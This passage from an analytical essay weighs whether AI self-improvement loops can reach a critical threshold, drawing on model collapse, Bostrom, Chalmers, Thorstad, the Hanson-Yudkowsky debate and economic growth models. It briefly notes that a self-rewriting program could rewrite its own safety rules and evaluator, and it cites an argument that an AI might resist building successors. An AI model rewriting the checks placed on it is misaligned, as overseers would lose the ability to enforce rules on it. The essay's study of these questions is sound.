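Yampolskiy worries about errors that do no visible harm at first. They are hard to detect and can build on one another over many generations until "a critical mass of such errors" breaks the system or distorts its judgement of later versions. He also points out that most changes involve trade-offs, so a tester has to decide, for example, how to compare a version that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. And nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. This is a real problem for open-ended work, but a judge doesn't always have to be as capable as what it judges, since anyone who knows the rules of chess can see which of two programs won.

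### Models trained on their own output

When a language model trains on its own unchecked text, nothing separates the improvements from the mistakes. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on text that its predecessor had written, then repeated this for several generations. The text got worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. This gradual loss of quality and variety is called model collapse.

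When a model learns from text written by another model, rare information tends to disappear first. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions some unusual fact, and a model writes 10,000 sentences for its successor to learn from, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact, and the successor can't learn it from that text. Zhang and colleagues also cite a result by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) that even a tiny fraction of model-written text can stop a larger training set from improving a model.

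Later work showed that collapse is avoidable. In the best-known experiments, each generation's text largely or completely replaced the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the real data and added each new generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical model, the error then stayed below a fixed limit no matter how many generations followed, and the language models they trained this way did not collapse either. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that filtering the generated data with a verifier could prevent collapse, even if the verifier made mistakes.

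Model collapse need not be an obstacle for a system that can keep its original data or check its new data, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Model collapse is good evidence that a self-improvement loop decays when nothing checks its results, but it is poor evidence against loops that include such a check.

### The introspection threshold

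Zhang and colleagues propose that a system must know enough about itself before it can improve itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can reconstruct its own source code and compute with it. They use this theorem to design a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version, which then does the same. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of structure. They call the ability to simulate one's own operations introspection.

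They prove that such a program can eventually turn into any other program, but the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. The program writes out strings of symbols in turn, starting with the shortest, until it reaches the target's code and becomes the target. For a target of only 1,000 binary digits, this takes about 10³⁰¹ rounds, and the program cannot recognise which target would be an improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove separately, using Rice's theorem, that no evaluator can recognise improvements in general. Their design instead evaluates a limited stretch of simulated behaviour, so it still needs a good test.

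Zhang and colleagues also prove that the structure is necessary, but only under demanding conditions. The system must be able to make any edit to its own code, and it must not receive any of that code from outside. Such a system clearly needs a complete description of itself. But a loop can improve without being able to change all of its code, and an ordinary program can read its source code from a file. Zhang and colleagues regard a system that gets its code from outside as dependent on external support. Under the critical-mass claim, a file need not count as outside help, since nobody is supplying improvements.

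For language models, they have in mind a more demanding kind of introspection, which would require the system to have a model of how it processes inputs, why it makes mistakes and how it would respond to changes. They find only fragments of this in current models, and the evidence is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign of such an advantage in the models' judgements about language.

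Missing self-knowledge probably isn't what stops current loops from sustaining themselves. Human researchers have improved language models for years without being able to simulate one in their heads or explain most of what goes on inside it. They try a change on a small model, measure the result and keep what works. An AI system could improve its successors the same way. Better self-knowledge would probably still help by raising the share of good proposals. For example, if 20 percent of proposals were good instead of 5 percent, the test in the earlier calculation would be good enough. But the benefit could be gradual, with no threshold of its own. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their threshold is sharp, and say that the right structure would not guarantee better performance.

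Their work has a clearer implication for safety. A program that can rewrite all of its code can rewrite any safety rule in that code and the evaluator that protects the rule. They conclude that a rule can be guaranteed only if something outside the program enforces it, where the program cannot make changes.

### Where checking is cheap

Self-improving loops are most likely to succeed in mathematics and code. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, and its false-pass rate is close to zero. If the rate were exactly zero, every accepted proposal would be good, even if only one in a million passed. The loop would then need enough computing power to keep trying, but not good judgement about each attempt. AlphaZero had a similar advantage because the rules of chess determine who has won.

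A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. It cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended or whether it is worth proving, and Lenat's AM had trouble with the second of these. For code, a proof can show that a faster program gives the same output as the old one for every input, and timing both programs can confirm that the new one is faster. Ordinary tests cover only some inputs, so they can miss a deleted safety check.

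Some of AI research is nearly as easy to check. A program can verify that a new method of matrix multiplication gives the right answers, or measure how well a small model predicts text it hasn't seen. Reliable measurements like these could support many rounds of self-improvement. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out can require an expensive training run. Checking whether a new model is better at choosing research problems takes even longer, because someone has to wait for the research and then judge it. A loop that relied on quick checks would therefore improve most reliably at tasks with definite answers, and could remain poor at choosing what to work on.

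## How a loop below the threshold could reach it

Premise 3 is that something can bring the loop to the threshold. Below it, the loop's own improvements die out, so help has to come from outside. If a programmer speeds up one module by hand, the effects fade like those of any other gain. The help has to change the loop so that every later gain leads to more improvement. People could design a system that is good at improving itself, or a blind search could find one by chance. People and AI systems could also improve AI together, with the AI gradually taking over the work.

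### Designing a seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Its programmers start with primitive parts that already work together as a complete but very weak mind, and use whatever intelligence it has to help build the rest. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes something closer to the critical-mass claim, a program of minimal intelligence that rewrites itself over many iterations until it reaches human level. Yudkowsky had rejected this idea, writing that developers cannot rely on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core" and that recursive self-improvement would not be an easy way to get AI in the first place.

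He also admitted a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI's intelligence to build the same AI. A weak AI can understand only small parts of itself, so it must start with those, using simple measures of success that its programmers supply. He expected development to go through stages. At first, the AI is no more useful than an optimising compiler. Later it can improve a handful of its components, and very occasionally a big improvement by the programmers sets off a smaller one by the AI. Then the AI takes over a good part of the work, although nearly all the progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. After that, both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time.

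Self-improvement becomes open-ended only if making every improvement the AI can see makes it smart enough to see enough new ones. This threshold is close to a reproduction ratio of one. Yudkowsky said that nobody had any idea where it was. He also warned against estimating the speed of self-improvement from human history, because human knowledge has grown at an accelerating pace while the brains that produce it have hardly changed. In a seed AI, the improver would start very weak and get better, so early progress could be slower than exponential and later progress faster.

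Nobody has built a general AI in this way. Current systems got most of their breadth from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not from parts that programmers designed to fit together. In a 2006 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that many of his opinions had changed and that he would no longer fall back on the word "complexity". One of his 2002 predictions has held up well. He thought an AI might surpass people at programming before it matched them in general, because people have no natural sense for code. Language models are unusually good at programming, but plentiful examples and automatic tests probably explain more of this than any special sense for code.

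### The circularity objection

The chicken-and-egg problem leads to a serious objection to the critical-mass claim. To raise its own reproduction ratio, a loop has to find improvements that nobody built into it, work out how its parts depend on one another, and choose which ideas are worth testing. Doing this repeatedly, for whichever part is limiting the loop, takes general research ability. If the modules lack this ability, people have to supply it until the modules gain it. If the modules already have it, then most of what people mean by general intelligence was there before the loop reached the threshold, so the threshold didn't produce it in either case.

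Some proponents of an intelligence explosion accept the second of these descriptions. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* gives one absolute prerequisite, that an artificial general intelligence must be smart enough to understand its own design. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnologist and critic of fast takeoff, calls many overnight-explosion scenarios circular because they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point", as quoted in The Daily Omnivore.

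The best reply is that research ability could be narrower than general intelligence. A program might become very good at inventing and testing algorithms while knowing nothing about contracts or drug trials. A loop of such programs could pass the threshold first and acquire other abilities afterwards. This is possible, but it makes the claim depend even more on premise 5, since the loop would still need a reason to acquire them.

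Another reply is that general intelligence has to come first, and the threshold explains how it then grows far beyond the human level. This preserves Good's argument about an ultraintelligent machine but gives up the idea that narrow modules produce general intelligence. Human-level ability might not be enough for that growth, either. Yampolskiy points out that programmers have access to their own "source code", DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. The comparison slightly understates AI's prospects, because researchers have written down how they train a neural network and can easily change the procedure, even if they can't explain what the trained network does.

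### Evolution and blind search

Evolution is a counterexample to the strict form of the circularity objection, because it produced general intelligence without having any. Yudkowsky conceded that a loop could in theory do the same, and he found this disturbing because he could not see how to give such a system human moral concepts.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, compares evolution with Lenat's program AM, which stalled as its concepts became more complicated. He argues that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he infers that evolution has some way of keeping the search manageable as complexity increases, and thinks programmers could adapt it to software. This is an interesting argument for open-ended search, but Hall doesn't identify the technique. He also reports that genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutation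 and selection, reached the same limit as AM.

Evolution is also a very inefficient design process. It involves no planning, so every step has to be useful when it occurs. Yudkowsky gives the example of five genes for the parts of an eye, each present in 20 percent of a population. If the genes are independent and all five are necessary, only one individual in 3,125 has a working eye. A human designer could add all five parts at once.

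The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. The largest known training runs have used less than a trillionth of that. A software search might need far fewer operations than evolution did, because its designers can choose what to select for. It might also need more. Anyone asking the question must live on a planet where general intelligence evolved, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion, so evolution's success on Earth is weak evidence about how likely such a search is to succeed.

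Evolution produced people without having to become a better designer, and mutation and selection worked in much the same way for most of that time. It therefore shows that a blind process can produce general intelligence, given enough time and a rich environment, but it provides little evidence that a set of modules can raise its own reproduction ratio past one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search takes far less computation, but only because the language model that proposes the changes can already read and write code.

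### People and AI improving AI together

In the remaining route, AI never has to start the process alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with an equation for how fast an AI's intelligence rises:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. At first, people supply almost all of the effort. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the AI starts to supply more of it than everyone else combined.

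Suppose people supply 100 units of effort a year, and the AI supplies a number of units equal to its capability score, which starts at 10. Each extra point of capability takes 10 units of effort. The AI reaches the crossover, at a score of 100, after about six years. Without its own contributions, it would take nine. Its help is useful throughout, and nothing special happens at the crossover.

The crossover also differs from the threshold. When the AI does half of the work, making it 1 percent better raises the total effort by only 0.5 percent. But its next 1 percent gain takes 1 percent more effort, because 1 percent of a higher score is more points. The reproduction ratio at the crossover is therefore one half, and in this example it reaches one only if the AI does all the work. If each 1 percent gain made the next one only 0.5 percent harder, the ratio would reach one at the crossover.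 If each gain made the next one more than 1 percent harder, the ratio would stay below one even if the AI did all the work.

Much therefore depends on recalcitrance, which Bostrom expected to fall. He suggested that a project might be one insight away from a much better system, or that an AI which learned to read well could quickly absorb a whole library. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to this part of the book, adds that a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. It also gives reasons for optimisation power to rise, including the investment a human-level AI would attract. The Lifeboat Foundation also expects new money and talent to speed up AI before self-improvement does. These are good reasons to expect faster progress, but purchased hardware and newly hired researchers are outside help. Today's language models have also already read much of the internet,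 so most of the gain from reading came before they could do AI research.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), the information scientist Sebastian Benthall argues that Bostrom doesn't justify his assumption of low recalcitrance. Benthall examines prediction, an ability that any dangerous AI would need. An ideal reasoner's predictions depend on its starting assumptions, its data and its computing power. By rewriting its own software, an AI can get closer to the best predictions that its data and hardware allow, but each step is harder than the last, and going beyond that limit takes more data or hardware. Benthall concludes that policy should focus on access to data instead of on runaway self-modification.

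He is right that such a limit exists, but his argument doesn't show that current systems are near it. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while recent language models train on trillions. Better learning methods might close much of that gap without new data. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* also argues that gains at different levels of a system could multiply, even if the returns at each level decline. And an AI can collect data or earn money for hardware unless somebody prevents it.

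However, collecting data takes time. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates agents that improve by choosing which ideas to test. An agent that always picked the best available idea needed 9.4 units of time to finish when a test took one unit, and 902 when a test took 100. Luuk also proves that an agent that finds the best idea nine times in ten, and otherwise guesses, can be at most nine times as fast as one that finds it one time in ten. This limit holds for tasks of any difficulty, but it assumes that both agents test ideas one at a time. A thousand copies of an agent could run a thousand tests at once if they had the equipment.

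Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, its cooperation also matters. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have much the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems, including its own successors. Such fear could stop the process only after the AI had goals and some foresight, which a code optimiser lacks. An AI that knew how to give its successor the same goals would have less to fear. Its developers might also fail to notice its reluctance, or use a different system for the work. Still, the argument is a useful corrective to models in which AI labour automatically goes into better AI.

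### One researcher or a whole field

Even an AI as capable as a good researcher might make little difference. Hall estimates in *Kinds of Minds* that about a thousand top people work on the core questions of AI, so one human-level system would add about 0.1 percent to the field's efforts. In his 2007 paper, he concludes that unlimited feedback requires a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He observes that people don't improve themselves explosively as individuals, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit.

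The usual reply is that software can be copied and sped up. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than 20 years, but a trained AI can be running on another machine within minutes. Salamon (2011) argues that if human efforts are enough to create AI, a large population of sped-up AIs could cause a rapid cascade of further improvements.

Suppose a company can run 10,000 copies of a system that works at the speed of a good researcher. The copies work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they do the work of 42,000 people. Adding them to Hall's thousand gives 43 times as much labour. Many of the copies will duplicate each other's work, which Jones's equation allows for by raising labour to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, research would go about 9.5 times as fast. If the field already had 10,000 people instead of a thousand, the same copies would make it only about 2.7 times as fast. Both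 figures assume that the copies have enough computing power for their experiments.

Hall also considers copying and speed. He imagines taking the ten smartest people one knows, removing their egos and duplicating them a hundred times. An AI equivalent to that group could improve itself about as fast as the whole field was already improving AI. It would also have to choose between research and paid work, as a company does when it decides how much profit to reinvest. He expects hardware alone to make a human-level system a thousand times as fast within ten years, enough to produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This assumes the computing power for a given price doubles every year. If it doubles every 18 months, the gain over ten years is only about a hundredfold.

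Given numbers like these, Hall's objection implies a delay, possibly a short one. His point about communities is a stronger argument. An individual scientist can get stuck in one way of thinking, while a community contains people with different biases, one of whom may be right. Ten thousand copies of one system may all get stuck in the same way of thinking. Developers can give the copies different instructions or combine several systems, but nobody knows how much of a community's variety this can reproduce.

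Hall also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But coding is one of the things language models do best. This shortens the delay he had in mind, because programming is a large part of AI research.

### A lone project or a whole economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether one small project could pull ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

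Hanson's opening example closely resembles the loop of self-optimising modules. Companies use tools to make better tools, and sometimes tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. Such a group can improve very quickly for a while, but these "storms" usually run out soon. Hanson says that no more than three in human history have been big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagines a firm, UberTool, that wants a few million dollars to push a set of tools through such a storm in private and come out ahead of everyone else. An investor would be right to doubt the plan, because most improvements depend on many small innovations from other firms.

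He also discusses Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California, which in the 1960s built computer tools for its own use, including the mouse, so that its staff could invent better tools more quickly. The tools were excellent, but the laboratory did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that this loop was not recursive enough, since a mouse does very little to improve the brain of the person who designs the next mouse. In his view, an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be different. He also argued that AI projects with different designs might find it hard to trade parts of their systems, so each would depend mostly on its own progress.

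Both thought growth could become extremely fast. Hanson had studied the shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and believed a similar shift could make the world economy double in months or even weeks. He expected many firms to take part, much as Burtsev's linked laboratories can be supercritical together even when none is supercritical by itself.

A leader's advantage depends on how long its lead is relative to the time capability takes to double. A project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. If ideas leak to the rival within a week, even monthly doubling gives the leader an advantage of less than 20 percent. So Yudkowsky's scenario requires both fast improvement and good secrecy.

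So far, Hanson has been closer to right about the size of the project. The companies that build the best AI systems have thousands of employees and enormous computing bills, and they use each other's published methods and hire each other's staff. Competitors have often caught up with a leading model within months. But Yudkowsky was closer on how AI would be built. One model can now write code, translate and answer legal questions, whereas Hanson expected AI to need a large stock of separate tools and knowledge. None of this settles what would happen above the threshold, the stage they were mainly arguing about, because nobody has reached it.

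### Whether weaker self-improvers come first

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI takeoff would be gradual. He reasoned that before any AI is very good at improving itself, there should be one that is mediocre at it. Companies would use the mediocre one too, so research and the economy would speed up before the better one arrived. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

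Yudkowsky had often pointed out that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains but very different achievements. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or develop technology, so a sudden jump in these abilities is unsurprising. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every version as useful as they can.

When the two discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky didn't deny that weaker versions come first, but he doubted that they would transform the economy, since regulation and slow adoption hold back many industries. He also thought the version that finally mattered might work far better than its predecessors. His doubt about the economy has held up so far. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are already mediocre self-improvers, yet world output still grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. This is weak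 evidence, though, because Christiano's prediction was about the last few years before a very rapid takeoff.

If the reproduction ratio rises slowly, the arithmetic supports Christiano. Like Fermi's pile, a loop near the threshold strongly amplifies what people put in, so they should be able to see it approaching the threshold. But at a ratio of 0.9, where each gain is eventually worth ten times as much, 90 percent of that benefit takes 22 trips round the loop to arrive, or 11 years if each trip takes half a year. A loop that went from 0.5 to 0.9 and on past one in only two years would give much less warning than you would expect from the tenfold figure. If a single discovery raised the ratio from 0.3 to 3, there would be almost no warning.

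### The route that laboratories are on

AI companies are following the route in which people and AI improve AI together. Their researchers increasingly use AI for coding and experiments, but the companies still need people. Yampolskiy calls this indirect recursive improvement, and in 2015 he hesitated to call it self-improvement because the scientists stayed the same. That objection matters less as AI does more of their work. Seed AI and blind search are now mainly parts of this process, in systems that edit their own code or test many variations.

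This makes premise 3 much more plausible, because people can keep raising the ratio for as long as they are willing to pay for it. But it also changes what reaches the threshold, because the loop now includes researchers, chips, data and a language model that could already do a wide range of tasks before it contributed much to its own development. No large company is trying to build a set of narrow modules that reaches the threshold by itself and becomes generally intelligent as a result. If a ratio passes one, it will most likely be that of a whole company or industry.

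## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

A company whose reproduction ratio rises above one also has to keep it there. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the company may run short of computing power, data or time. Premise 4 is that neither problem will bring the ratio back below one before the loop has produced general intelligence.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

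1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't require sudden change. He supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm they can improve or run for longer.

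The third premise repeats Good's step. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creators. If it is also 10 percent better at designing intelligent systems, it can build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. This depends on the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which means the reproduction ratio is at least one. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, or for every kind of AI. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10 percent gains are enough to reach it. But if each gain is only half the size of the last, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

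Chalmers adds that the process need not start at the human level. A far less intelligent system could start it if it could design a better system with the same ability, which is close to the critical-mass claim. He says that humans are still the clearest example of this capacity, and that it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent will have it.

He reserves the word "defeater" for whatever prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create better ones. Disasters and resource shortages are situational defeaters. Disinclination and active prevention are motivational defeaters, which he thinks are the most likely. He treats diminishing returns separately, as perhaps the most serious "structural obstacle". The other structural obstacles are that humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He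 also considers "correlation obstacles", which arise if other abilities don't increase along with the one that amplifies itself.

This classification leaves much of premise 4 outside his argument. His conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, and he counts a shortage of resources as one, though he admits that the line between defeaters and other obstacles is blurry. He says that foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of AI+, and that such systems would probably find ways to exploit more.

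Chalmers argues only briefly for the proportionality thesis. He says that even a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out that it is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer, so the example shows the importance of design skill, not intelligence, and that it isn't obvious Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms seem right to the extent that one example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations. Chalmers's fallback is that even if the gains in intelligence shrink, a limited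 gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad disputes a more ambitious claim than premise 4, namely that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach the human level.

Thorstad argues that claims of accelerating growth in machine intelligence are extraordinary and so need extraordinary evidence. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model in which the world's population reaches infinity in 2026. That model fitted the past well, but population growth has since slowed.

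That comparison can also support the other side. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that the population growth rate had risen over the last million years roughly in proportion to the number of people. More people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. Accelerating growth therefore has a long precedent. The acceleration ended when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. A company with more efficient AI, by contrast, can immediately get more work out of the same chips. This makes the claim less extraordinary, but Thorstad is right that somebody still has to show the feedback is strong enough.

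Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the ones that are easy to catch go first. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more labour and money into them. This undermines a calculation in which Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had doubled capability every 18 months, which would mean that improvement was getting easier.

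Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves and not from who works on them. He concedes, though, that AI would cope better with the growing amount that each researcher has to know. But progress can speed up even while each step gets harder, if better software enlarges the AI workforce faster than the difficulty grows, a comparison that Jones's equation makes exact.

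The third objection concerns bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that limit progress no matter how plentiful everything else is. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a project's work time without limit but can't speed up the rest, the project can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad concludes that fast and sustained self-improvement has to overcome every major bottleneck, including slow steps such as building factories. In Luuk's simulations of digital work, an agent that nearly always picked the best idea finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the 100 real ideas also needed slow outside authorisation.

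However, a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and the slow tenth of the work could shrink. If a step holds everything else up, a company has a strong reason to redesign the work so that it needs the step less often. Whether it can do so depends on the step, so we can't conclude much from the general argument. Computing power is probably the most important bottleneck for AI research, and there is some evidence for this.

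Thorstad also points to physical constraints. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely makes overheating harder to avoid, and a new factory costs billions. Growth must eventually run into such limits. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows general intelligence on very little power, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. Physical laws are therefore unlikely to stop a self-improvement loop below the human level, although current kinds of chip or neural network might.

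Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

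This objection depends heavily on the choice of measure, as the earlier chess ratings example showed. Thorstad anticipates such replies and invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is one candidate, though it covers a narrow range of tasks. Ord describes its growth as exponential or perhaps faster.

Chalmers's own argument has the same weakness, as he admits. If it succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10 percent each time, but their logarithms rise by a fixed amount, which is a smaller percentage each time. He therefore needs a scale that fits people's intuitions about intelligence. Economists avoid part of the problem by measuring how much research AI can do with a given amount of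 computing power. This quantity has a natural unit and directly affects how fast the loop can go.

### Jones's equation

In Jones's model, which the chain-reaction analogy led to earlier, the rate at which technology improves is

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to the growing number of people available to do research.

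If AI does all the research, let A again be the efficiency of its software, and let C be the computing power devoted to research. The amount of research labour is then

L = C × A.

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

With C fixed, this gives the growth exponent of 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

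If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months, and AI becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little under six years.

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If the first again takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half years, and a thousandfold gain takes about 20 years. This loop is subcritical because any one gain's effect on later progress fades. But it keeps improving without human help because its AI researchers keep working. A fully automated laboratory could therefore make very large gains without being supercritical.

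In both cases the model sets no upper limit on growth. Ord notes that diminishing returns alone can never halt growth in models of this type, but he thinks this is only because the models use simple powers. An equation with a different form could easily level off.

λ may also differ between AI and human researchers. Thousands of copies of one model may produce the same ideas, which would lower λ for AI. Burtsev cites a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. However, a company can use better software to run each copy faster instead of running more copies. Doubling a researcher's speed adds no duplicate work, although experiments still take as long as before.

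### Estimates of the returns ratio

Forecasters often combine the two powers into a returns ratio, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When effort grows steadily, the ratio equals λ divided by β, so the threshold is again one. The ratio is 1.4 in the first example above and 0.67 in the second.

Bloom and colleagues' figures for semiconductors show that ideas can get much harder to find without the returns ratio falling below one. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over that period, research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about every two years, or some 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in the number of transistors. A ratio this high does not mean that AI chip designers would set off an explosion, since a new design is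 of no use to them until somebody has built factories and made the chips.

In agriculture, by contrast, Thorstad reports that rich countries increased spending on research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. If yields were growing by about 2 percent a year, the same equation gives a ratio of at most about 0.6. Research gets harder in both fields, but only in agriculture does the difficulty grow too fast for this kind of feedback to offset.

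AI software could resemble either. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that returns could be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. In 2025 simulations, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used returns ratios from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The middle value is just above the threshold and the range extends well to both sides, so nobody should be confident about which side AI research is on.

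Better statistics may not narrow the range of estimates much. The number of researchers, their computing power and the efficiency of their software have all grown together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. If the estimates credit researchers with gains that came partly from bigger experiments, they are too high for a self-improvement loop with fixed computing power.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

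Jones's equation has no separate term for experiments. If AI research needs large experiments, a company could have a million AI researchers waiting for the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

The answer depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, more careful planning and cleverer small experiments can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below one, each input is of limited use without the other. Whitfill and Wu work out when software efficiency grows explosively if AI can replace human researchers and computing power is fixed:

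| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly one | λ × labour's share is greater than β |
| Below one | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Labour's share is the weight of labour in research relative to computing power. In the earlier case with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, growth accelerates if the elasticity is above one. If the elasticity is exactly one and labour's share is 60 percent, the left-hand side falls to 0.42 and growth no longer accelerates. If the elasticity is below one and the condition held, even human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

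However, an elasticity below one doesn't necessarily make the bottleneck tight. If labour and computing power start out equally important, an infinite number of AI researchers could only double the effective research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, but could multiply it by 16 at 0.8 and by about 500 at 0.9. The feedback would still eventually fade, but a loop might produce large gains first.

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measure how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. In their baseline version, a 1 percent rise in relative wages went with a rise of about 2.58 percent in computing power per employee. An elasticity of 2.58 means that the two inputs can easily replace each other.

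The second version measures computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without more experiments.

The two versions disagree because they use different prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which looks like substitution toward the cheaper input. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at nearly full size rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share on those experiments too, which suggests that they could not do without them.

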